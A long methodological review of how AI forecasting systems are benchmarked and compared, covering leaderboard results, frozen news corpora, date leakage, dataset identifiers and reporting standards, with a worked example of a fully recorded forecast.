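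Metaculus offers a more direct test, in which people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The latest difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. The scoring rule differs from ForecastBench's, but the result makes rough parity more believable than the extrapolation alone would.

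### What the leading teams disclose

For *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, two of the teams described their methods to the institute. xAI gave Grok the question, web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running Python code, then averaged eight forecasts.

Cassi's system wrote smaller questions and search queries, retrieved pages through Tavily and filtered them for relevance and recency. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 made forecasts, and another model analysed their reasoning and combined the forecasts. If the result differed a lot from the market price, a model reviewed it and could change it. Cassi didn't calibrate the final probabilities because it found they were already well calibrated.

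These descriptions are useful, but they omit the prompts, the number of searches and the pages the systems read, all of which a run record would include. The Forecasting Research Institute says Cassi has since improved how its system gathers and organises information, but gives few details. Torchcast, the company with the top three entries on the preliminary board in July, disclosed only that it used several agents and a mix of its own and commercial models. The institute's summary doesn't describe Google DeepMind's method.

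### Shared evidence and open search

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago, gives every model the same context for each question. Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* reports that the company's Foresight V3 took first place there, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and argues that the ranking reflects reasoning ability. The company has an interest in that conclusion. Because the context was the same for every model, Foresight V3 can't have won by finding better pages, but it may have benefited from what it learned in training. Prophet Arena also can't identify the best complete system, because it doesn't test how well models search.

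In FutureX, the source of OracleProto's questions, agents do their own searching. One prompt in *Futurex Online*, its question set for late August 2026, is for the exact quarterly revenue of the electronics company Keysight. A high score may come from the model, from its search provider or from a tool that handles company filings well. The prompt calls for one number and no probability, so no one could compute a Brier score from the answer.

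ForecastBench's tournament lies between the two. It gives all systems the same questions and stored market prices, but they find the rest of the evidence themselves. Lightning Rod's model can therefore rank differently on the two benchmarks without contradiction. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range* puts Foresight-v3 fourth on ForecastBench, with an index of 67.7 against the superforecasters' 69.3.

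### BLF against three stored submissions

Murphy used the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) for the atlas question. At each step, the model updates a structured note, the *belief state*, with its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The word "Bayesian" applies only loosely, since the model writes each new probability directly instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule.

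Murphy compared BLF with Cassi's system, Grok 4.20 and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B, the best search-based systems on the April leaderboard. He used their stored forecasts, so he needed no help from the companies. He chose the rounds of October 26 and November 9, 2025, partly because these systems had taken part in them. Cassi had entered both rounds, Grok only the first and Foresight only the second. Murphy used 100 market questions and 100 dataset questions from each round.

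| Brier Index, unadjusted | October 26 | November 9 | All available |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | No entry | 70.5 |
| Foresight-32B | No entry | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Market price and base rates | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.9 |

The last row is a baseline without a language model. It copies the market price on market questions and uses historical frequencies on dataset questions.

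BLF leads Grok by 2.8 points in the last column, but by only 1.4 on the October round, which both forecast. The lead is larger in the last column because BLF's average includes the November round, in which it did especially well and Grok had no entry. BLF's lead over Foresight is smaller in the last column, at 4.0 points, than on the November questions that both answered, where it is 5.6, because BLF's average includes its weaker October score.

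Converting the scores in ForecastBench's order gives similar results. BLF's lead over Grok falls from 2.1 to 1.2, and its lead over Foresight rises from 4.1 to 5.1.

The baseline scored 1.8 points higher on the November questions than on the October ones, but Cassi scored slightly lower, so the November questions were not easier for every system. On market questions, BLF was 0.1 points behind the market price in October and 5.1 points ahead in November. Much of its overall advantage on market questions therefore comes from the November set of 100 questions.

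### What pairing adds

A *paired comparison* scores two forecasters on the same questions and forecast dates. It subtracts one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question, then averages the differences. If both forecasters did badly because of a surprising election result, most of that shared error cancels.

Question difficulty explained 62% of the variance in performance across versions of BLF, and 35% remained after also accounting for the version. If that 35% is independent noise, comparing versions on different questions requires about 2.8 times as many questions as comparing them on the same questions with equal precision ((62 + 35)/35 ≈ 2.8). Using the same questions may help less when the systems come from different companies, because versions of one system probably share more mistakes.

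Pairing also changes which of BLF's leads are convincing. The overall lead over Foresight is highly significant, and the lead of 2.4 points over Cassi is significant at the 5% level. The lead over Grok is not significant (*p* = 0.51). These *p*-values may be too low, because the test treats forecasts for different dates on the same dataset question as independent, when a stock that has risen after 30 days is more likely to be up after 90. The *p*-values are also not corrected for the number of comparisons. Under a stricter test, the lead over Foresight would probably still be significant, but the lead over Cassi might not be.

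### A backtest against live forecasts

Pairing gives both systems the same questions, but the rivals forecast before the outcomes existed, while Murphy ran BLF on questions whose outcomes were already known. ForecastBench required teams to upload forecasts on the forecast date itself, so Cassi's came in on October 26 and November 9, Grok's on October 26 and Foresight's on November 9. Bastani and colleagues also date the Grok run to October 2025. Murphy used the leaderboard of April 20, 2026.

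Only BLF could therefore have benefited from leaks. Murphy's audit flagged search results for 14 of the October round's 200 questions. Leaks would account for BLF's whole lead over Grok if they had moved its forecasts from 50% to the correct answer on six of the 100 market questions. Most of the flagged results probably had a much weaker effect, but the audit didn't measure it. Leaks are less likely to explain the lead over Foresight, which is four times as large.

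BLF also used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out after both rounds, while Cassi used o3 and GPT-5, and xAI used an early preview of Grok 4.20. Gemini's stated cutoff is well before the questions' dates, but the release-date rule would exclude every question. Foresight's handicap was its size. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B* describes a 32-billion-parameter model built on the open model Qwen3-32B, which is probably far smaller than Gemini. Outsiders can download Foresight and test it with new evidence, but they can't recover what it read in November 2025.

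Murphy could also fit BLF's calibration to outcomes from the same two rounds, though never to the questions being scored. The rivals had to finalize their methods before those outcomes were known. This advantage was probably small, because Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibrating Gemini's forecasts.

Other differences favoured the rivals. They could search the web as it was on the day, while BLF searched an altered web through filters that also removed legitimate pages. Grok could read posts on X from that morning.

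All four systems used the crowd's estimate on market questions, according to Murphy, but they may have used different versions of it. The price in the question file was ten days old, and a live system could look up the current one. *The copier line* found that the current price scored 0.077 and the stored price 0.084, a difference of about 1.3 index points. If BLF used the stored price and Grok looked up the current one, Grok had an advantage about two-thirds the size of BLF's 1.9-point lead on those questions.

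The stored market price probably accounts for much of every system's score on market questions. ForecastBench ran its own models with and without that price, and *The copier line* found that adding it raised their typical market index from 51.5 to 68.1. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

### Accuracy without a cause

The stored forecasts support the finding that BLF's backtest was more accurate than Foresight's live forecasts on the same 200 questions. They don't show whether the cause was the belief state, the newer model, the search engine, the averaging of five runs or some leaked pages. Murphy does not claim that BLF would have won live.

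Murphy's experiments inside BLF are better evidence about causes, because they change one part at a time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the belief state raised the index from 70.2 to 73.2. With GPT-5.4, it lowered the index from 71.2 to 70.8, a change that could be due to chance. Murphy doesn't know why the effect differed between the two models.

In the second result, BLF with GPT-5.4 scored 70.8, the same as Cassi on the same two rounds. This version of BLF used plain averaging and no calibration, but those simplifications barely changed the Gemini version's score. BLF's whole lead over Cassi therefore seems to depend on using Gemini. Cassi might have gained as much from the same change of model, but that can't be tested with its stored forecasts.

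A private team can help show how much one part of its system contributes by entering versions with and without that part in the same round. Cassi did this with the step that reviews forecasts far from the market price. The version with the review beat the version without it by nearly 0.01 in Brier score, more than half of Cassi's 0.017 gap to the superforecasters at the time. Since both sets of forecasts are public, outsiders can check the size of the effect and see which questions it came from, without access to Cassi's code. xAI could test the effect of search in the same way, by entering Grok with and without access to X.

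## Frozen news collections that others can reuse

ForecastBench's stored forecasts can show that one system beat another, but nobody can give a new model the pages that Cassi's system or Grok read in October 2025. With a *frozen corpus*, a fixed collection of dated documents that every system searches, researchers can test a new model on the old evidence, change one part of a system and run it again, or check whether a forecaster missed a fact it could have found.

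### Pages saved before the outcome

FutureSearch has built three benchmarks of this kind. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which has hundreds of questions and tens of thousands of web pages for each. FutureSearch uses New York's 2025 mayoral election to illustrate how it collects the pages. In June, its agents would collect everything they could find about the candidate Zohran Mamdani, mostly news but also datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. A model tested after the election could search those pages without learning that he had won.

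The second benchmark, BTF-2, covers October to December 2025. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) kept 1,417 of 1,499 yes/no questions after removing those with unclear rules or doubtful outcomes (*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). Each question has about 10,100 stored pages on average.

The team used BTF-2 to separate research from judgment. Four models first did their own research in the stored pages. In a second test, all four read the same research summaries, which FutureSearch had prepared earlier, and couldn't search for more.

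| Brier score | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude was best when it did its own research, and Gemini was best when all the models had the same evidence. FutureSearch concludes that Claude is better at research and Gemini has better judgment. But the prompt also affects the scores. A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the same summaries from 0.141 to 0.129, a gain as large as its lead over Claude in that test.

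The saved records can also show why a forecast failed. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. The Claude agent ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and forecast 30%. None of the searches mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit began. In a second run, the agent found the summit through a broader search of the same collection, but gave it little weight and forecast 35%.

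Liptay and colleagues report that BTF-2 can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004, which is slightly more than Bridgewater's lead over the superforecasters.

### Stored pages in a live ranking

FutureSearch has published BTF-2's questions, rules, outcomes and research summaries, along with the forecasts and reasoning of its own best system. Anyone can recompute that system's score or test another model on the summaries, which takes little compute because each is only about 12,000 characters long. But outsiders have to email the company for access to RetroSearch, the software that searches the stored pages. Until they have it, they can compare how models judge evidence but not how models search for it.

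RetroSearch imitates an ordinary web search. FutureSearch describes the steps:

1. It sends the agent's query to Serper, which returns Google's current results.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and other archives.
3. It removes any result for which it has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes new previews from the stored text.
5. The agent receives the remaining results in Google's format.

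RetroSearch stores fixed copies of pages but selects among them using Google's current ranking. This allows ranking leakage, and the same query may return different pages next year. Suppose eight of Google's ten current results for the Brazilian bill report its approval. RetroSearch has no stored copies of those pages, so the agent would receive only the other two, even if the database contained hundreds of relevant pages. As newer pages push older ones down Google's list, a model tested later could have less to read than one tested earlier.

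Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Research Bench* that agents using RetroSearch's stored pages performed about as well as agents on the live web. This supports using stored pages in general, but the test used 89 research tasks rather than forecasts, and it doesn't show how well the search works once a collection is several years old.

### A search index that stays fixed

A team can avoid changes in search ranking by running its own search software over a fixed set of articles. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) does this with 7.36 million articles from CC-News, a public archive of news pages saved by the nonprofit Common Crawl. It replays the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026. Agents answer 330 questions without a list of possible answers, and decide when to update a forecast and when to move to the next day. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, ranked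 the correct answer first 25% of the time.

*Forecast-Dojo*, from September 2026, uses the same archive but fixes the forecast dates, so that every model answers the same question on the same days. The paper releases its code and data. The corpus contains 18.8 million English-language articles from March 2025 to May 2026, after filters for text quality and duplicates.

The questions come from 1,568 resolved events on Polymarket, some with yes/no answers and most with several options. Each event had to be open for at least eight days, be actively traded on most of those days and have a result that was in some doubt. A language model also had to judge that the corpus contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. Only 230 of the 13,920 events from the evaluation period passed every filter.

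One of these filters may make the market look less accurate than it is, because it removes events for which the market's forecast was confident and right but keeps those for which it was confident and wrong. Together with a check for price movements, it removed 45 of the 423 evaluation events left at that stage. If those events had passed the evidence check at the same rate as the others, about 27 would have entered the test. If the market scored near zero on all of them, its average score would fall from 0.498 to about 0.45. The models would probably do well on these easy events too, so the gap between their scores and the market's might change less.

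The number of forecast dates per event grows with the square root of the number of eligible days, from a minimum of three to a maximum of ten. An event with 25 eligible days gets five dates, and one with 100 gets ten. The software divides the event's life into equal periods and picks one day from each, favouring days when the market price moved a lot or many articles appeared. It excludes the last two days before the market closes, when news reports may already contain the result.

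On each date, an agent can search articles dated up to that day, read their full text and run Python code, for example to project a running total forward. In one version of the test it starts from scratch on every date, and in another it keeps a notebook with its current forecast, evidence and open questions.

The training and evaluation events are split by date. The 1,338 training events opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and the 230 evaluation events between March and May 2026. Events that spanned both periods are in neither set. A random split could have put two markets on the same election into different sets, letting a model learn the answer to one by training on the other.

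If the recorded closing time is when trading actually stopped, the calendar split may include markets that resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in Halawi and colleagues' questions. The data are public, so others can check for such markets.

### Twelve models and a different Brier scale

Twelve models made four forecasts on each of the 797 combinations of event and date. The table shows five of them.

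| Multi-option Brier score | No tools | Tools | Tools and notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.896 | 0.699 | 0.696 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

These scores look terrible beside the 0.131 that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on BTF-2, but they are sums of the squared errors on all the options. If a model gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first one wins, the score is

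0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

This scale doubles the usual score for yes/no questions, but 190 of the 230 events have more than two options, so halving the table's scores would not convert them to the usual scale. It is more useful to compare them with the score for giving every option the same probability. The best model's error is 29% below that score, and the market's is 35% below it.

The scale could mislead someone comparing results. Forecast-Dojo also trained a small Qwen model on records of a larger model's research. Its score on yes/no events improved from 0.704 to 0.539 (lower is better), which appears to beat GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score of 0.546. On the usual yes/no scale, however, 0.539 is about 0.27, worse than always answering 50%. FutureSim uses another version, one minus the same sum of squared errors, so higher scores are better and making no forecast scores zero.

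All 12 models did better with tools than without. The notebook improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the apparent improvement from 0.554 to 0.546 seems to come from fewer unusable answers. The software replaces these with equal probabilities, and their share fell from 4.5% to 0.5% with the notebook. Where both versions gave a usable forecast, the notebook version was worse by 0.001. The notebook more clearly reduced cost, by 8–33% for the five commercial models.

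The market's lead of 0.048 over the best model may reflect better information as well as better judgment, because traders could use polls, social media and private information that the news archive lacks. A small timing difference favours the models, which can read articles from the whole forecast date, while the market price is an average over that day. Even so, the market's score improved more as events unfolded, from 0.597 in the first third of an event to 0.438 in the last third, while the average model using tools without a notebook improved from 0.670 to 0.606.

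Repeating these tests is possible but expensive. GPT-5.5 with tools and no notebook cost $5.85 per forecast, so all 3,188 forecasts would cost about $18,600. Making only one forecast per event and date would cost about $4,700.

### Training on one period and testing on the next

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the environment in *ALPHABET*. Their method, AlphaBet, trains a model to search for evidence and report probabilities, and bases the reward on the Brier score at each forecast date. They applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released on July 28, 2025. To avoid training on outcomes the model might remember, they used only the 1,028 training events from August 2025 onwards.

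The news came from a CC-News corpus built with Forecast-Dojo's protocol. Training improved the model's score on the 230 evaluation events from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), about the same as the newer GLM-5 scored in the original test. The model also improved on FutureX questions, from 0.612 to 0.528, so the gains from training were not limited to one benchmark.

This shows that the environment can be reused, but not yet that outside researchers can reuse it easily, because the two papers share a lead author and several other authors. Two teams that follow the same protocol may also collect different articles. AlphaBet's gain over its own starting model is a fair comparison even so, but its near tie with GLM-5 is reliable only if both models searched the same files.

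### The date of an article

A news page can have a publication date, a modification date and a crawl date, which is when a crawler saved it. Forecast-Dojo takes the date from the page itself where it can, using the publication date for 58.6% of its articles and the modification date for 28.3%. It uses the crawl date for the remaining 13.1%.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of how fake news articles can mislead forecasting systems, dates every CC-News article by when the crawler saved it rather than by the date on the page, because the page dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Its forecasting system also ignores articles saved more than 60 days before the forecast date.

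Either rule can admit an article that the other excludes. Suppose a model must make a forecast on April 12, and three articles have a publication date but no modification date.

| Article | Date on the page | Date saved | Forecast-Dojo | Lu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a court hearing | April 10 | April 14 | Admits | Exclude |
| Preview dated by the day of the match | April 20 | April 10 | Excludes | Admit |
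| Profile of the judge | January 15 | January 16 | Admits | Exclude |

If people could read the court report on April 10, a forecaster on April 12 should have it, and Lu and Zhang's rule withholds legitimate evidence. But the archive contains the text as it stood on April 14, and an editor might have added the verdict on April 13 without changing the date on the page. Forecast-Dojo would then show the verdict to a model that is supposed to forecast it. Filtering by crawl date prevents this kind of leak, for the same reason that ForecastGym's retrieval times do.

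As a second safeguard, Forecast-Dojo has a language model read the 15 most relevant articles for each event and reject the event if they reveal the outcome. But GPT-5.6 Sol made about 137 searches, page reads and calculations per forecast, so it could easily have found articles that the check didn't cover.

CC-News is public and records when it saved each page, so an outsider could run the same model on the same questions under both rules. If the crawl-date rule gave worse scores, the difference could come from leaks or from the loss of timely news, so the next step would be to read the articles that only Forecast-Dojo includes.

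### Identifiers and versions

People who reuse a collection also need to be able to tell its questions apart. OpenForesight is a public set of about 55,000 forecasting questions that language models wrote from news articles. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) audited its six parts, which include a training set, a test set and a collection of sports questions. They found 429 cases in which two parts used the same question ID, but the questions and answers were different in every case because the numbering starts again in each part. Someone who compared only the IDs could mistake these cases for serious leakage between the parts.

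The mistake matters only when someone relies on the IDs. A researcher who matched forecasts to outcomes by ID alone could score a forecast about a football match against the result of a court case. Removing duplicates by ID might delete hundreds of valid questions. Combining the ID with the name of the part avoids both errors.

Unique IDs would not reveal every overlap between training and test questions. The audit compared IDs and exact wording, so it could not detect two differently worded questions about the same event. A model could have trained on one and been tested on the other. Adding an event ID to each question would help whoever splits the data keep all questions about one event in the same set.

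A question should keep the same ID when its wording or outcome is corrected, and a version number should record the change. A benchmark's name alone is not enough to identify the set of questions used. FutureSearch's results page lists 2,386 questions in its third benchmark, BTF-3, including 371 with numeric answers. A FutureSearch article gives 1,907 questions, including 392 with numeric answers, as does Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. The larger set has fewer numeric questions, so it can't be the smaller set with questions added. Epoch AI takes its scores from FutureSearch's results page, so a reader could easily match a score from one set with the description of the other.

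The news text supplied with the questions also needs a version label. Sarfati and colleagues also used an unpublished edition of OpenForesight with about half as much news text per question. Its test questions are a subset of the public ones, with the same wording and answers, but a model tested on both editions would read different articles. The label "CC-News" is equally imprecise, since FutureSim drew on 141 news sources and Lu and Zhang drew on about 10,600 publishers.

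### What a frozen collection leaves out

Every fixed collection is smaller than the web. Forecast-Dojo's check for sufficient evidence and for leaks removed 148 of the last 378 candidate events (39%). English-language news covers the remaining questions well, so a model's score on them may be a poor guide to its performance on obscure topics.

Missing evidence also makes failures harder to interpret. Liptay and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult BTF-2 questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The team could not tell whether the stored pages lacked a crucial fact, the agent reasoned badly, or the outcome was a genuine surprise.

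To widen coverage, FABench, a benchmark with 287 questions, combines an offline archive with live web search and screens the live results for later information (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*). An agent can then find pages that are missing from the archive, but the result again depends on how well the screening works and on what the web contains that day.

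Frozen collections also age quickly. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, already seemed to use later knowledge on BTF-2's questions. Forecast-Dojo's evaluation events had all closed by the end of May 2026, so they can't fairly test the newest Claude models, whose stated cutoff is June. They may not be a fair test for some of the original 12 models either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff is February 16, leaving a three-month margin after the cutoff would limit the test to forecast dates in the second half of May.

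BTF-3 has the same problem. Its forecast dates fall in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, second on the leaderboard, has a May cutoff. Even a rule based only on stated cutoffs would exclude that model. FutureSearch kept the model and looked for signs that it remembered outcomes. The model got none of five multiple-choice questions about May events right, including one on the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. This makes widespread leakage unlikely, but FutureSearch acknowledges that more recent background knowledge could help a model choose better searches.

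FABench's software can generate and resolve questions for any past date, which makes the benchmark easier to renew. CC-News keeps growing, so Forecast-Dojo's method can also produce test sets for later periods, though researchers would have to run the baselines again on each new set.

Search software can introduce later knowledge even when the articles stay the same. Forecast-Dojo ranks articles with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that converts text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. This model came out in 2025, before the evaluation events, so its training data can't include them. A 2027 replacement might return better search results partly because its training data reflected which people and places became important in 2026. The corpus's version record should therefore include the ranking model along with the articles.

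Copyright limits what teams can share, even if a public archive holds the articles. A team that starts from CC-News can publish its filtering code and a list of archive files, and others can rebuild the corpus from those. The rebuilt corpus will match the original only if the archive still holds the same pages and the filters work the same way. FutureSearch gathered its pages itself, so outsiders can't rebuild its collection from a public archive.

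## Reporting standards: what a forecasting paper would have to disclose

Even with a shared news collection, outsiders can't fully check a forecasting result unless they know which articles the model read, which version of the model ran and what the software did when a run failed. Only the people who ran the test can record those details. Several fields have standards for such records, and one recent audit measured how much AI papers disclose.

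### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to choose between two published scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. The scores were about ten points apart. The two reports used different software to run the model, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores 12 well-known benchmark papers on disclosure in five fields. Eight introduce tests for AI agents, which use tools over many steps. The other four introduce older tests with fixed questions, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Each field gets 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if disclosed, and a paper's score is the average over the fields that apply.

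| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent tests, mean | Older tests, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks and grading software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software around the model, its tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
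| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The original SWE-bench paper, for example, scored 0.5 for identity, 0.5 for inference settings and 0 for the other three fields, an average of 0.20. It gives the number of tasks (2,294) but no version number for the dataset or the grading software.

The exact averages are uncertain because a single auditor scored each paper once, and some of the decisions seem inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both report the sampling method and the number of attempts but omit the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for this and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, an older coding benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and got 0. Giving MBPP a 0 would lower the average for the older tests from 0.66 to 0.59.

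In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, slightly raises the average for agent tests, from 0.36 to 0.38, although they suggest that it lowers the average.

The sample was also small, and none of the 12 papers introduces a forecasting benchmark. A forecasting paper could get full marks in all five fields without stating the model's training cutoff, the date filter or whether the model saw market prices. The audit's main advice to benchmark authors is to publish a fingerprint of the software environment so that others can run the same one. If a forecaster searches the live web, the pages it finds could still change even when the software is the same.

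The auditor found omissions in the descriptions of methods, but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the evaluation software write the disclosure after every run. They released a template for this and additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source agent programs.

### Checklists and file formats from other fields

Epidemiologists began work on a reporting standard for forecasts in 2019. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist of 19 items. A panel of 46 people helped develop it by rating the importance of draft items over several rounds.

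Several EPIFORGE items apply directly to language models. Authors should state whether they made the forecasts in real time or retrospectively, how far ahead they forecast and which simple baseline they compared against. They should also report how many models they considered at each stage of testing, which matters when a team picks a design and reports its score on the same questions, as Bridgewater did. Authors may withhold data or code, such as Bridgewater's MarketLiquid, if they explain why.

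EPIFORGE has no item for a training cutoff or a date filter. Authors could describe search results as input data, but no item covers saving the results or recording when they searched.

At least some reviewers use the EPIFORGE checklist to grade other people's work. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of disease risk from *Aedes* mosquitoes, turned the checklist into nine criteria worth up to two points each. Its use in reviews doesn't show how many forecasters follow it in their own papers.

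The *hubverse* is a set of file formats and software for projects in which many teams forecast the same thing. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly two dozen projects use it. One is FluSight, the flu forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had collected 13.8 million rows of forecasts from 70 models by June 2025. One submission shown on a CDC page has 5,865 rows.

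Each row holds one prediction, with columns for the model, the target, the dates, the type of prediction and its value. Software checks each file against the project's rules and can catch a missing column or an invalid date before the forecast enters the collection. Outcomes go into a matching file, so anyone can join the two and compute scores. A yes/no question would fit easily, with "Yes" as the category and 0.57 as the value.

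The hubverse's suggested column "forecast_date" gives the day the model ran, while "reference_date" gives the starting point of the prediction. These dates are usually close together in a live test but may be a year apart in a backtest, so a record needs both. In the hubverse, "sample" means one simulated outcome, such as 52 hospital admissions. Five runs of a language model that each return a probability are not samples in this sense, so a project would have to add a column for the run number.

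The format has no standard place for the articles a model read. Teams describe their models in a separate file, and each project decides what that file must contain. A forecasting project could therefore require the file to list the model's cutoff and search provider.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for results from any AI test. By May 2026 its public database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record can include who ran the test, the model, its settings, the score and whether lower scores are better. An optional file can hold every answer and, for agents, every tool call, so it could store a forecasting agent's searches and their results.

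The main record has fields for the test time and the record's creation time, but none for the forecast date or the model's cutoff. Users could put these dates in a field for additional details, but they might format them differently, which would make the records hard to search.

The size of the database is also a poor measure of how many developers use the format, because about 71% of the results come from one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of their 31 source formats equal weight, on average only 23% of records included the temperature setting and 27% included the service that ran the model. A shared format makes missing information visible, but it can't recover details that nobody recorded.

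Even so, the shared format helped the team find problems that average scores would have hidden. The team reran 14 tests from HELM, a well-known evaluation project, and compared individual answers. On one test, the same instructions had selected different examples in the original run and the rerun. On another, the official record contained only empty answers, scored as zero, while the rerun produced real ones. Failures are hidden in the same way when forecasting software enters 50% for a failed run and the paper reports only the average score.

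Medicine has a reporting checklist specifically for language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, by Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), has 19 main items and 50 subitems; 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every type of study. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that older medical AI checklists don't account for models that give different answers to the same input. TRIPOD-LLM is meant for biomedical research, so it is a better guide to reporting prompts and settings than to reporting market prices or question resolution.

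Some researchers already follow the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, as Gumus (2026) does in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence. But a checklist doesn't ensure that authors disclose more. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to published studies and found that they often left out details of their prompts and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found that only one of eight studies cited the guideline and none published its prompts in full, though some of the studies may be older than the guideline.

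The table compares the audit's five fields with the three general-purpose or forecasting standards.

| Information | Audit's fields | EPIFORGE | Hubverse | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live test or backtest | No | Yes | From submission times | No |
| Forecast date | No | Forecast horizon only | Yes | No |
| Date of the run | Yes | Recommended for published forecasts | Submission time | Optional |
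| Training cutoff | No | No | If the project adds it | No standard field |
| Individual forecasts | No | Recommended | Yes | Optional |
| Search results | List of tools only | As input data | No | Optional |
| Whether the model saw the market price | No | As input data | If the project adds it | No standard field |

### One forecast, fully recorded

A run record for forecasting could combine parts of these standards. OracleProto's ten elements cover the questions, model and scoring rule, but leave out the evidence and the steps for turning several runs into one probability.

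The example record below uses an invented question, model and numbers. The question is whether a city council will approve a new tram line by October 31, 2026. A tick means that outsiders need the field to recompute the score, rerun the system or compare it with another.

| Field | Example | Recompute | Rerun | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question ID and version | tram-014, version 2, with full rules | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
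| Forecast date | September 20, 2026 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Time of the run | September 20, 12:00–12:20 UTC (live) | | | ✓ |
| Model and settings | example-model-2026-06-30, temperature 1, prompts attached | | ✓ | |
| Cutoff and its source | March 2026, developer's model page; released June 30 | | | ✓ |
| Search provider and query times | Provider A, advanced setting; four queries, 12:01–12:09 UTC | | ✓ | |
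| Filters | Prediction-market sites blocked; no date filter | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Stored evidence | Text of 18 results, in the order returned | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Market price | 60% at 12:00 UTC, hidden from the model | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Individual samples | 60%, 70%, 70%, 80%; one run timed out | ✓ | | |
| Aggregation | Mean of completed runs: 70% | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Calibration | Platt scaling, *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0, fitted on 400 questions resolved by August 31 | ✓ | ✓ | |
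| Final forecast | 78% | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Outcome and its source | Yes, council minutes of October 28 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Score | Brier score, yes/no version: 0.048 | ✓ | | ✓ |

The entry for aggregation shows why a short description can be too vague. "We averaged five runs" could mean that the software left out the failed run or counted it as 50%. Counting it as 50% would lower the average to 66% and the calibrated forecast to 73%, and would worsen the Brier score from 0.048 to 0.073.

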